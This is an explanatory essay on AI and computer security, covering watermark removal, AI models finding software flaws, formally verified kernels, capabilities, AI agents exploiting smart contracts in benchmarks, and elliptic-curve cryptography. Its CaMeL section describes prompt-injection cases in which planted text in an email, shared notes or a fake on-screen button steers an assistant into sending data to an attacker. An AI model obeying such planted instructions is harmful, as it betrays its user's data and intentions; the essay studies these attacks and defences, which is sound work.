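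A text watermark might work by secretly favouring half the words in the dictionary. In 1,000 words, ordinary writing would contain about 500 favoured ones, give or take 16, so a text with 700 almost certainly came from the generator. If someone replaces nine words in ten without knowing which are favoured, about 520 remain, a number that ordinary writing could easily contain. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak (one of the designers of the warhead protocol) and others proved that a similar attack works against any watermark under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether a changed version is as good as the original, and must be able to make small random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to almost any other good answer. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats this until the result is almost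 unrelated to the original. This doesn't require knowing how the watermark works, but it may take very many steps, so watermarks will still catch people who don't try to remove them.

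## Software with proofs of correctness and minimal permissions

The Nikon camera signed a false picture because of a mistake in its software, although its signature scheme was sound. All the tools in the earlier sections run on software that may contain such mistakes. In 2026 an AI model found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used it to forge certificates without breaking any encryption, and then run, for example, a fake bank website that looked genuine.

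Two old ideas could make such mistakes rarer or less harmful. Programmers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and they can give each program only the permissions it needs.

### What AI models found in ordinary software

The model that found the wolfSSL flaw was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

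The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one, and separate copies then started on the most promising files. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash the machine remotely.

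Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, shows how subtle these mistakes can be. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means that the block doesn't belong to any slice yet. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, so the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an unassigned block as part of that slice and writes outside its own memory. The flaw had been there since 2010, and other testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random files without finding it.

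An attacker also has to turn a flaw into an exploit, a working method of attack. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, did this for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. By November, even free models could help a beginner find flaws. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience took six hours to find a serious flaw in a plug-in that more than 40,000 websites use.

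### How far repairs have kept pace

Anthropic has also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
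| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. In May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs, known as patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

The security company VulnCheck doubts that the findings matter as much as Anthropic suggests. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and fix quietly.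 In May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders can check only part of this claim. Anthropic publishes a hash of each open-source finding before revealing it, a commitment like Ana's sealed bid.

Anthropic accounts for a small share of the software flaws being published. The number published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers found attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August. The total for 2025 was 127, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers think attackers are using AI to work out from patches which flaws they fix, then attacking people who haven't installed them.

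Installing patches quickly is also risky. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) lists outages in November at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase that rushed patches may have caused. It also reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the flood may have peaked. In August, Anthropic made a stronger model available to more defenders and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

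More money and better models will speed up repairs, but searching for flaws never proves that none remain. If defenders repair 99 per cent of a thousand flaws, an attacker can still use any of the other ten.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and decides which program may use which memory, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel follows its specification.

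The theorem states that the specification allows every behaviour of the kernel's C code. To prove it, the team matched states of the code with states of the specification. They showed that whenever the code takes a step from a matching state, the specification permits a step that leads to another matching state. If the two match at the start, they therefore still match after any number of steps.

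Suppose the specification allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, and the C code runs the first program in a queue. The code meets the specification as long as everything in the queue is ready, so the team has to prove that no other part of the kernel ever puts an unready program there. About 80 per cent of the properties they proved were facts like this, which must stay true whatever the kernel does. The whole proof implies that the kernel never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation.

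The original proof assumed that the hardware, the code that starts the machine, the management of fast memory and 600 lines of low-level code all worked correctly. It also assumed that the compiler correctly translated C into instructions for the chip. Later work extended the proof to the translated instructions for one type of processor, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. Other proofs showed that, on a properly configured system, no program can gain permissions beyond those the designer allowed, or read or alter another program's data without permission.

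According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group worked, attributed 12 of these to proving the kernel correct and 10 to building the necessary tools. It estimated that doing it again would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for ordinary engineering without a proof. Testing had found 16 mistakes, and work on the proof found 160 in the C code, plus about 150 in the design and 150 in the specification.

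### Attackers on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this approach in a programme called HACMS, first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter (DARPA (2025)). In 2013, before the changes, hackers working for DARPA broke into the helicopter's computers and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

The engineers proved only part of the helicopter's software correct. They put seL4 on the mission computer, which receives orders from the ground and passes them to the computer that flies the helicopter. The camera's software ran on Linux inside a sealed-off compartment. A separate component checked that orders came from the ground station, and only this component could pass them on. An attacker who took over the camera's software could therefore do what they liked inside its compartment, but could not steer the helicopter.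 Boeing's engineers did most of the work, although they were not specialists in proof.

The hackers then had six weeks with the helicopter and more access to its computers than real attackers could expect, but still failed to disrupt it, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself in Arizona during an attack by rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. A safety pilot was on board but never touched the controls. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some systems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

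Six weeks of failed attacks would be modest evidence on their own, especially now that AI can search for flaws much harder than those hackers did, but they complement the proof. The proof covers every possible attack on the kernel's verified code, including attacks nobody has thought of. The test also checked parts outside the proof, such as how the engineers had connected the components. The designers did not try to prevent radio jamming.

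### The confused deputy

The Linux compartment was safe to lose because it had so few permissions. On an ordinary computer, a program usually has all the permissions of the person who runs it, and it can be tricked into misusing them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A company's compiler had permission to write to a billing file to charge its users. It also let each user choose a file for its notes on errors. One user chose the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills with its notes.

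The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two parties and no way to distinguish whose authority it was using.

Capabilities solve this problem. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants permission to use it. Instead of giving the compiler a file name, the user must hand over a capability for the file. He has none for the billing file, so he cannot get the compiler to write there. The compiler has its own capability for that file and uses it only for bills. The seL4 kernel stores all capabilities, so a program can use or pass on the ones it has but cannot forge new ones.

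### CaMeL and the hostile email

An AI assistant that reads and sends someone's email can also easily become a confused deputy. A stranger can email it instructions to forward a bank statement. The model receives its owner's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and may follow either. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that applies capabilities to this problem. Suppose Nora tells her assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." The meeting notes are in a shared file, and an attacker has added an instruction to send the document to the attacker instead.

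1. A first model sees only Nora's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds Bob's address and the document's name in them, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. A second model reads the notes and fills in the address and the document's name. It cannot send email or use any other tool.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with the people allowed to read it. The address came from a file that other people can edit, and only Nora and Bob may read the document.
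5. Before sending, the software checks a rule that allows an address from an untrusted source only if its owner may already read the document.

The attacker may fool the second model into returning his address instead of Bob's. But he cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without seeing the notes. He also fails the check in step 5, so the software stops or asks Nora. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, though they describe what may be done with the data and are not references that a program uses to access it.

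On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of assistant without protection. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. It does worst when the next step depends on the content of a message. For example, if Nora asks her assistant to do whatever her manager asked for in the latest email, the first model cannot write the program in advance.

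The guarantee does not cover whether the assistant's reports are true. If Nora asks for a summary of an email, the sender can still make the summary false. An attacker may also learn a secret indirectly, for example by counting how many times the program repeats a visible action, if that number depends on private data. If the software asks Nora for approval too often, she will probably start to click "yes" without reading.

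Later results have strengthened the case for this kind of design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences that mostly relied on training, instructions or filters to make models resist attack. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Allen and colleagues also argue that protections inside the model will not be enough as agents gain more access and that the surrounding system must supply guarantees.

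Extending CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen is harder, because what they should click next depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the first model write a full plan beforehand, with a branch for each situation it expects. This kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker cannot add steps but can still display a fake button to steer the assistant into the wrong branch.

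### Proofs written by AI

Proofs have so far taken too much work for most software. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a program of a million lines would need 27 million lines of proof. But AI models can now write long proofs, and nobody has to trust the model, because a small checking program goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. A buyer who distrusts both the AI and the software company can run the checker herself, which would be useful to rival states inspecting each other's equipment.

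Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues measured this ability in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), with 12,504 formal specifications. For each, a model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three systems for writing and checking such proofs. Much of the difference comes from the tools, because Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

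These tasks were mostly short, and models have improved since. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a compression library used almost everywhere, as a Lean program. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Zlib is real software, though much simpler than a browser. The result suggests that writing proofs may soon stop taking most of the effort, and that deciding what to prove will take more of it.

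Models are less reliable at writing specifications than programs. In *VERINA*, a 2025 set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best general-purpose model wrote a correct program 61 per cent of the time but a correct and complete specification only 51 per cent of the time. It proved 3.6 per cent of the programs correct on the first try. A proof checker can't catch a wrong specification, because it only checks that the proof is valid for the statement it is given.

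### A proof attached to each action

Proofs of program correctness help little with an AI agent, because nobody can write a specification for billions of weights. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes checking the agent's actions instead. When requesting an important action, the agent would have to attach a succinct proof that the action obeys a stated policy. The receiving system would check the proof and refuse the action if the check failed.

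Gabbay's method turns a policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. The statement a = b becomes (a − b)², which is 0 only when a and b are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if they are all 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if either number is 0.

Suppose a company's agent may pay an invoice only if the amount matches the purchase order and the money goes to account 17 or account 42. The policy becomes

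(amount − order)² + (account − 17)² × (account − 42)² = 0.

If the order is for 300 and the agent pays 300 to account 42, the left side is 0 + 625 × 0 = 0, and the payment is valid. If it pays account 50, the left side is 1,089 × 64 = 69,696, and no valid proof exists. The agent proves that the left side is 0 and sends the proof with the payment request and a label identifying the policy. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could keep the purchase order secret from the bank.

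The bank doesn't need to know how the agent works or whether someone has hacked it. But if the bank could see the order, it could compare the numbers itself without a proof, so the proposal is most useful when the data are private or the policy takes a long time to check. The secret data must also be genuine, since a dishonest agent could invent an order for 300. The purchasing department could prevent this by signing a commitment to each order, which the proof would have to match.

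Gabbay provides the mathematics and some small examples, but no measurements of how long real proofs would take, and work to connect the method to existing proof systems continues. Gabbay also acknowledges that a certificate cannot show that the policy is wise or that the software translating it into arithmetic is correct. If an email persuaded the agent to pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, the payment would pass the check above.

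### What a proof leaves out

Proofs of software have the same weakness. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, in which you may have said something you did not mean or left out something you needed. It argues that a proof at least rules out mistakes by the programmers and leaves a smaller document to examine. This argument is good for a kernel, whose job is fairly easy to describe, but weaker for a web browser, and weaker still for a policy such as "do not deceive the customer", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

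A proof also doesn't cover anything outside its model. In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan used an AI agent to attack the Lean version of zlib with more than 100 million test inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and another flaw in an unverified part that reads archive files. Partial guarantees can fail in a similar way. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that keeps the customers of a cloud service apart, even though the program was written in a language designed to prevent such errors. The error was in a section where the language lets programmers switch off the protection.

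Hardware is usually outside the model too. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover timing. Suppose a program handling a secret key uses part of the processor's fast memory only when a digit of the key is 1. Another program on the same chip can time its own access to that memory and work out the digit, even though the kernel passed it no data. Designers can reduce such leaks by clearing the memory between programs or giving each program its own share, but this slows the system and depends on the chip behaving as its maker describes.

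The largest obstacle may be existing software. Peterson and colleagues say engineers have known most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities, since the 1960s and 1970s. They blame the slow adoption on a computing industry worth trillions of dollars that is built on insecure foundations. They also expect that after a disaster, people will spend more on the familiar methods that failed, because nobody wants to try something new in an emergency. They propose developing secure systems alongside the old ones, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old houses against earthquakes when they renovate. They would start with the software that runs the electricity grid.

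The helicopter is the best example of such a renovation, and AI could make others much cheaper by writing both the new code and its proofs. But sealing old software in a compartment protects only what is outside it. The helicopter's engineers could accept losing the camera. In an old banking system, however, the customers' accounts are inside the compartment with the flaws, so someone has to rewrite or repair the software that handles them.

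## AI agents that find and exploit flaws in smart contracts

Like the old banking system, a smart contract that holds deposits has its flaws in the same software that controls the money. It also gives attackers several advantages that a bank does not.

A smart contract's source code is usually public, as it was in 79 per cent of the 541 real attacks collected in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In the rest, an attacker could still download the compiled program and translate it back into something readable. Attackers can also copy a blockchain's entire state, including every balance and price, to their own computers and rehearse there unseen until an attack works. The real attack may then take a single transaction, which the contract executes immediately without human approval.

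Even when someone notices a flaw in time, it may be impossible to repair. Developers can plan for repairs by having users send requests to a small contract, called a proxy, which forwards them to the current version of the code. Only 153 of the 541 cases had a proxy, so nobody could replace the code in the other 388.

### Common flaws

Huang and colleagues classify the flaws by what is wrong in the code:

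| Flaw | Share of cases | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | The contract miscalculates what someone owns or owes |
| Price manipulation | 23% | The contract relies on a price that a trader can move |
| Access control | 18% | Anyone can use a function meant for the owner |
| Input validation | 17% | The contract accepts a value it should refuse |
| Reentrancy | 9% | The contract pays before it updates its records, as The DAO did |

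Suppose a lending contract accepts a little-known token as security and looks up its price on one small exchange. An attacker can manipulate that price by buying a lot of the token there, and might push it to ten times its usual level. The contract then lends him far more than the token is worth, and he keeps the loan and abandons the security. He may not need his own money for the purchases, because some contracts lend large sums without security as long as the borrower repays them within the same transaction. Developers can protect a contract by averaging the price over time or over several exchanges, but the average will then be slow to reflect a genuine fall.

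An attacker can also falsify a price before it reaches the contract. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that on 3 December 2026 someone forged a price update on Hydration, a lending and trading network, so that it valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars.

### SCONE-bench

Smart contracts also make it easy to measure how much an AI agent could steal, because researchers can run the attack on a copy of the blockchain and count the money. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test of this kind from Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It uses 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025, leaving out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people. The flaws can be very small. In November 2025 the trading service Balancer lost more than $120 million of its users' money because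 its code rounded a number in the wrong direction.

For each contract, an AI agent received the source code, a copy of the blockchain and a million units of the blockchain's currency. It had one hour to find a flaw and write a program that exploited it to take money. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent ended with at least 0.1 units more than it started with, which ruled out tiny profits from ordinary trading. Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51 per cent, and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

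Many of these thefts were public knowledge before the models' training ended, so a model might have remembered an attack instead of working it out. The researchers separately tested the models on 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents could exploit only 2 per cent of them, for about $5,000.

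The simulated takings doubled about every 1.3 months, but a few large cases determine this figure. Two contracts supplied 92 per cent of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. The value of an attack depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and little on the complexity of the code. It also depended on how thoroughly the agent exploited the flaw. GPT-5 took $1.12 million through a flaw in one token, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the same flaw against many more pools of money.

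The researchers then tried contracts with no known flaws. They selected 2,849 of the more than 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. These were the ones that issued a standard kind of token, had public source code and recent trades, and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each checked them once, and both found two previously unknown flaws, together worth $3,694.

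One of the two contracts had a function meant to estimate a user's rewards. The developers had forgotten to make it read-only, so each request for an estimate also credited the user with extra tokens. The other contract collected trading fees for the creators of new tokens. If a creator had not named a recipient, anyone could claim the fees.

The researchers could not reach either developer. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in the first contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

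### What an attacker needs to break even

GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would have made a profit of $218. That would hardly pay for the time it took to set up the scan, but the same figures can be used to work out when scanning becomes worthwhile. Let c be the cost of scanning one contract, p the chance that the scan produces a working attack, and v the average value of an attack. Scanning pays if

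p × v > c, or equivalently v > c / p.

Here p was 2 in 2,849, or 0.07 per cent, so an attack had to be worth $1,738 on average for the scan to break even. The two attacks averaged $1,847. But this estimate of p is very uncertain because it rests on only two successes. If GPT-5 had missed the more valuable flaw, worth about $2,500, the scan would have lost about $2,300. If the attacker had found that flaw in June, when it exposed more money, the scan would have made more than $16,000.

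Costs are falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by 70 per cent. Attackers can also raise p by skipping contracts unlikely to contain a profitable flaw. The table shows the effect of such changes.

| Situation | Value an average flaw needs for the scan to break even |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's scan in October 2025 | $1,738 |
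| Twice as many flaws per contract scanned | $869 |
| Scanning costs 70 per cent less | $521 |
| Both changes | $261 |
| Original scan by an honest finder who receives a 10 per cent reward | $17,380 |

The last row is a problem for defence. A thief keeps everything he steals, so he can afford to search for flaws too small to interest someone who lives on rewards. Small contracts may therefore attract few searchers other than thieves. Their developers are in a much better position, because they know which contract to check and can scan it for a dollar or two before anyone deposits money.

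### Stronger models and harder tests

In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test based on 117 flaws that auditors had found in 40 reviews of smart contracts. In OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Models did worse at defence. The best one detected 45.6 per cent of the flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

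OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, found that nobody could exploit in practice at least four of the flaws that OpenAI had labelled as serious in its EVMBench test. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, objected that about 36 of the test's 40 reviews were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. They collected 22 real attacks that took place after every model they tested had been released. The best agent detected 65 per cent of the flaws used in these attacks, but no agent exploited one in 110 attempts.

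Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts it was given, taking $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next best model. The exploits for these contracts had become public after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model tested. For models since Opus 4.5, the amount taken had doubled every 0.7 months.

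A better model explains only part of the difference, since older Claude models also exploited some of the 12 contracts. The test made this easier by giving each model eight attempts, which seems fair because real attackers can try as often as they like on a copy of the blockchain. The agents in SCONE-bench also start with a million units of currency, whereas those tested by Peng and colleagues had to obtain the tokens they needed for the attack. The free currency is more generous than the extra attempts, though real attackers can sometimes borrow what they need and repay it within a single transaction.

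In June, Huang and colleagues tested agents on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws in their own collection of smart contracts. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5 per cent for finding flaws and 23.4 per cent for repairing them. It scored 43.7 per cent for exploiting them, but the researchers had told it which function contained the flaw and what kind of flaw it was. It took $57.4 million in simulated money from 200 cases at a cost of $2.39 each, or $478 in total. Attackers could not expect such a return, because they would not know in advance which contracts were vulnerable.

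Repairs are harder because a contract must still work for honest users afterwards. The researchers could test repairs on only 94 of the 541 cases, partly because many contracts had no proxy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9 per cent of the tested cases, but only 1.1 per cent also let all the legitimate transactions through.

### AI as an auditor

Developers usually hire people to audit a contract before its release. To test how much of this work AI can do, the security company Dedaub gave AI agents the code from eight of its old audits but not the reports. Dedaub's auditors had found 61 serious flaws in this code.

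Mansouri published the results in *AI Smart Contract Audit* on 27 November 2026. On the six contracts in Solidity, the most common language for smart contracts, the typical agent found 45 per cent of the serious flaws, up from 23 per cent in June. Most of the gain came from better models. A single short request to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra now worked better than the elaborate systems Dedaub tested in June.

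Together, the agents found 32 of the 61 flaws, including 6 of the 8 most severe but only 15 of the 39 least severe. The flaws they missed were often in the contract's accounting or business rules, where the code may work as written and still be wrong. The agents also found 16 serious flaws that Dedaub's auditors had missed, though none in the most severe category. The auditors had worked without AI, so the experiment did not measure how well auditors and agents do together.

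Mansouri concludes that AI should not audit a contract alone. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. An attacker can choose any contract and needs only one flaw, and AI is already good at this task. But an auditor has to find as many flaws as possible in one particular contract.

Defenders have one advantage because they can look for flaws first. If a developer runs the best available agents and repairs what they find, an attacker with the same agents will find much less. The cost is modest, at $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines for a single request to a leading model and about $756 for Dedaub's most thorough system. But this protection weakens as models improve. A contract that passed an AI audit in June might fail one in November, so developers need to repeat the audits for as long as the contract holds money.

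If nobody can change the contract, a later audit can only warn its users. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports that when the Ethereum Foundation issued a security warning that affected Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of payments, the foundation could only advise people to withdraw their money.

### Losses outside the laboratory

Real losses from DeFi exploits fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, while AI was improving, then rose to $680 million in 2025 because of a few large thefts, according to Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*. Immunefi, which runs schemes that reward people for reporting flaws, considers the median loss more informative. That fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025, as reported in The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%*.

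Losses from cryptocurrency hacks fell to about $972 million in the first half of 2026, even though the number of attacks was the highest on record, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*. Immunefi found that flaws in contracts still contributed, but that the worst damage increasingly came from stolen keys, infrastructure failures and poorly protected privileged accounts.

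Losses also vary greatly from month to month. Another security company, PeckShield, counted $6.48 billion in October and $268.8 million in November. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that about half of the November figure came from one French bank. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) says that a third company, CertiK, counted nearly the same total for November and attributed $207.6 million of it, about three-quarters, to eleven breaches of digital wallets.

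SCONE-bench left out thefts that relied on stolen keys, so its results do not cover many of the worst losses. AI may also help thieves steal keys, for example by writing convincing messages to employees, but these tests do not measure that.

It is hard to tell how many real thefts involved AI. All the AI attacks in the tests above took place in simulation. On a real blockchain, a transaction looks the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, so investigators would usually need the attacker's own files or an AI company's logs to tell which it was. The thief who exploited the second SCONE-bench flaw four days after the agents found it may also have used an AI agent, or may have found the flaw by reading the code. White explains how attackers took money from Hydration and two other projects in late November and early December, but does not attribute any of the thefts to AI. The record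 number of attacks in early 2026 is consistent with AI having made attacks cheaper, but it could have other causes.

OpenZeppelin's founder has nevertheless called all of DeFi unsafe. Others think the fear is overstated and point to the long fall in losses. That fall is rather weak evidence about the future, because it mostly happened before AI agents could write working attacks. However, the largest and oldest contracts have survived years of attempts by people who could have got rich by breaking them, and a test that includes only contracts that were broken provides little evidence about these. The danger seems greatest for newer or neglected contracts that hold enough money to cover the small cost of a scan and that nobody is watching.

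### Whether people should be able to stop a contract

Commenting on SCONE-bench in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) repeated a more basic objection. He has long thought smart contracts are "a dumb idea" because they remove the human process, which is a security feature. A bank clerk who sees a customer's balance jump from £1 to £268 million will call someone before paying it out, and a court can order the money back. A smart contract pays at once. The deposit in the fishing agreement was convincing because nobody could interfere with it, but a thief also benefits when nobody can interfere.

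One defence is to let people pause a contract. A pause limited the damage from an attack on the blockchain ApeChain in early December. The attacker used a flaw to double his balance 28 times within one transaction, turning 1 token into 2^28, or about 268 million. No human could have reacted in time to stop that, but he still had to move the tokens to another blockchain to sell them. He had moved about 138 million, worth $9.87 million, when the operators froze the remaining 130 million. The pause also stopped the whole chain for everybody else.

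Delaying withdrawals gives people more time to react to a theft. Suppose a contract holds $100 million and allows withdrawals of at most $1 million an hour. If its operators need three hours to notice a theft and stop it, the thief gets no more than $3 million. But if all the depositors want to withdraw their money, the last of them will have to wait 100 hours. This might be acceptable for a savings contract, but probably not for an exchange, whose customers expect to trade within seconds.

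An AI monitor could react faster than a person, but it would also raise false alarms. If a contract handles a million transactions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will stop the contract ten times a day. Someone who learned what triggers the monitor could also shut the contract down on purpose. A proof that the code meets its specification avoids these interruptions, but if the specification contained the mistakes in business rules that Dedaub's agents missed, the proof would not catch them.

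Pausing or repairing a contract also requires somebody to hold a key, and stolen keys already cause much of the worst damage. White reports that in the theft from Pots Money on 29 November, an account with special powers created a billion new tokens and exchanged them for $5.71 million. A contract without such an account could not have lost money that way, so developers who add one to protect against flaws in the code may create a larger risk than the one they reduce.

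They can reduce this risk by dividing the powers. One key might only pause the contract, so a thief who stole it could disrupt the contract but take nothing. Changing the code or moving money could require several people to sign, followed by a wait of some days during which users who disliked the change could leave. This seems a reasonable compromise for a lending service whose users mostly fear theft. It suits the fishing companies less well, because a company about to lose its deposit would have good reason to bribe whoever held the pause key.

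## AI that finds weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Requiring several people to sign any change to a contract protects the money only if nobody can forge their signatures. The attacks on smart contracts exploited mistakes in programs without attacking the signatures. A weakness in the mathematics behind signatures would be worse, because it would affect every program that relies on that mathematics, including programs with a machine-checked proof. In 2026 AI models found such weaknesses, first in schemes that nobody had deployed and later in cryptography that protects the internet.

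### What a hardness assumption is worth

For many schemes, cryptographers can prove that a fast attack would also give a fast way to solve a particular mathematical problem, so the scheme is secure if the problem is hard. But Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the problem's difficulty is still an open question. Nobody has proved that any of the problems in common use is hard, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

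People trust the mathematical problems behind encryption because attempts to solve them have failed. RSA, the first practical public-key scheme, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which mathematicians have studied for about 350 years. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates only from the 1980s. Repeated failure is evidence that a problem is hard, but mostly that it is hard for the methods people have tried. Experts had reviewed SIKE, a candidate for a new American standard, for years before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

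Cryptographers already knew that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate, could break both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one that large, but the American standards laboratory NIST published replacements in 2024. These are part of post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that should withstand quantum computers. The discoveries of 2026 raised the possibility of the old schemes failing sooner, on ordinary computers.

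### The elliptic-curve problem

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. To add two points on a graph of the curve, we draw a line through them, find the third place where it meets the curve, and reflect that point in the horizontal axis. To double a point, we use the tangent at that point instead. The formulas for adding and doubling still work if we keep only remainders, as in the SecureDNA example. If we keep remainders after dividing by 17, the curve has 18 points and a "zero", and adding the point G = (5, 1) to itself repeatedly reaches all of them.

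Suppose Ana's private key is 13. Her public key is the point Q = 13G, which is 13 copies of G added together. She can compute Q quickly by repeatedly doubling G, which gives 2G = (6, 3), 4G = (3, 1) and 8G = (13, 7). Adding 8G, 4G and G gives Q = (16, 4). For a private key of 256 binary digits, this takes about 400 doublings and additions. The elliptic-curve problem is to find 13 from G and Q.

An attacker could try every multiple of G, but it is faster to compute different mixtures of G and Q until two of them give the same point. Here, 3G + 2Q and 16G + Q both give (7, 11). Subtracting 3G + Q from each leaves Q = 13G, so Ana's private key is 13.

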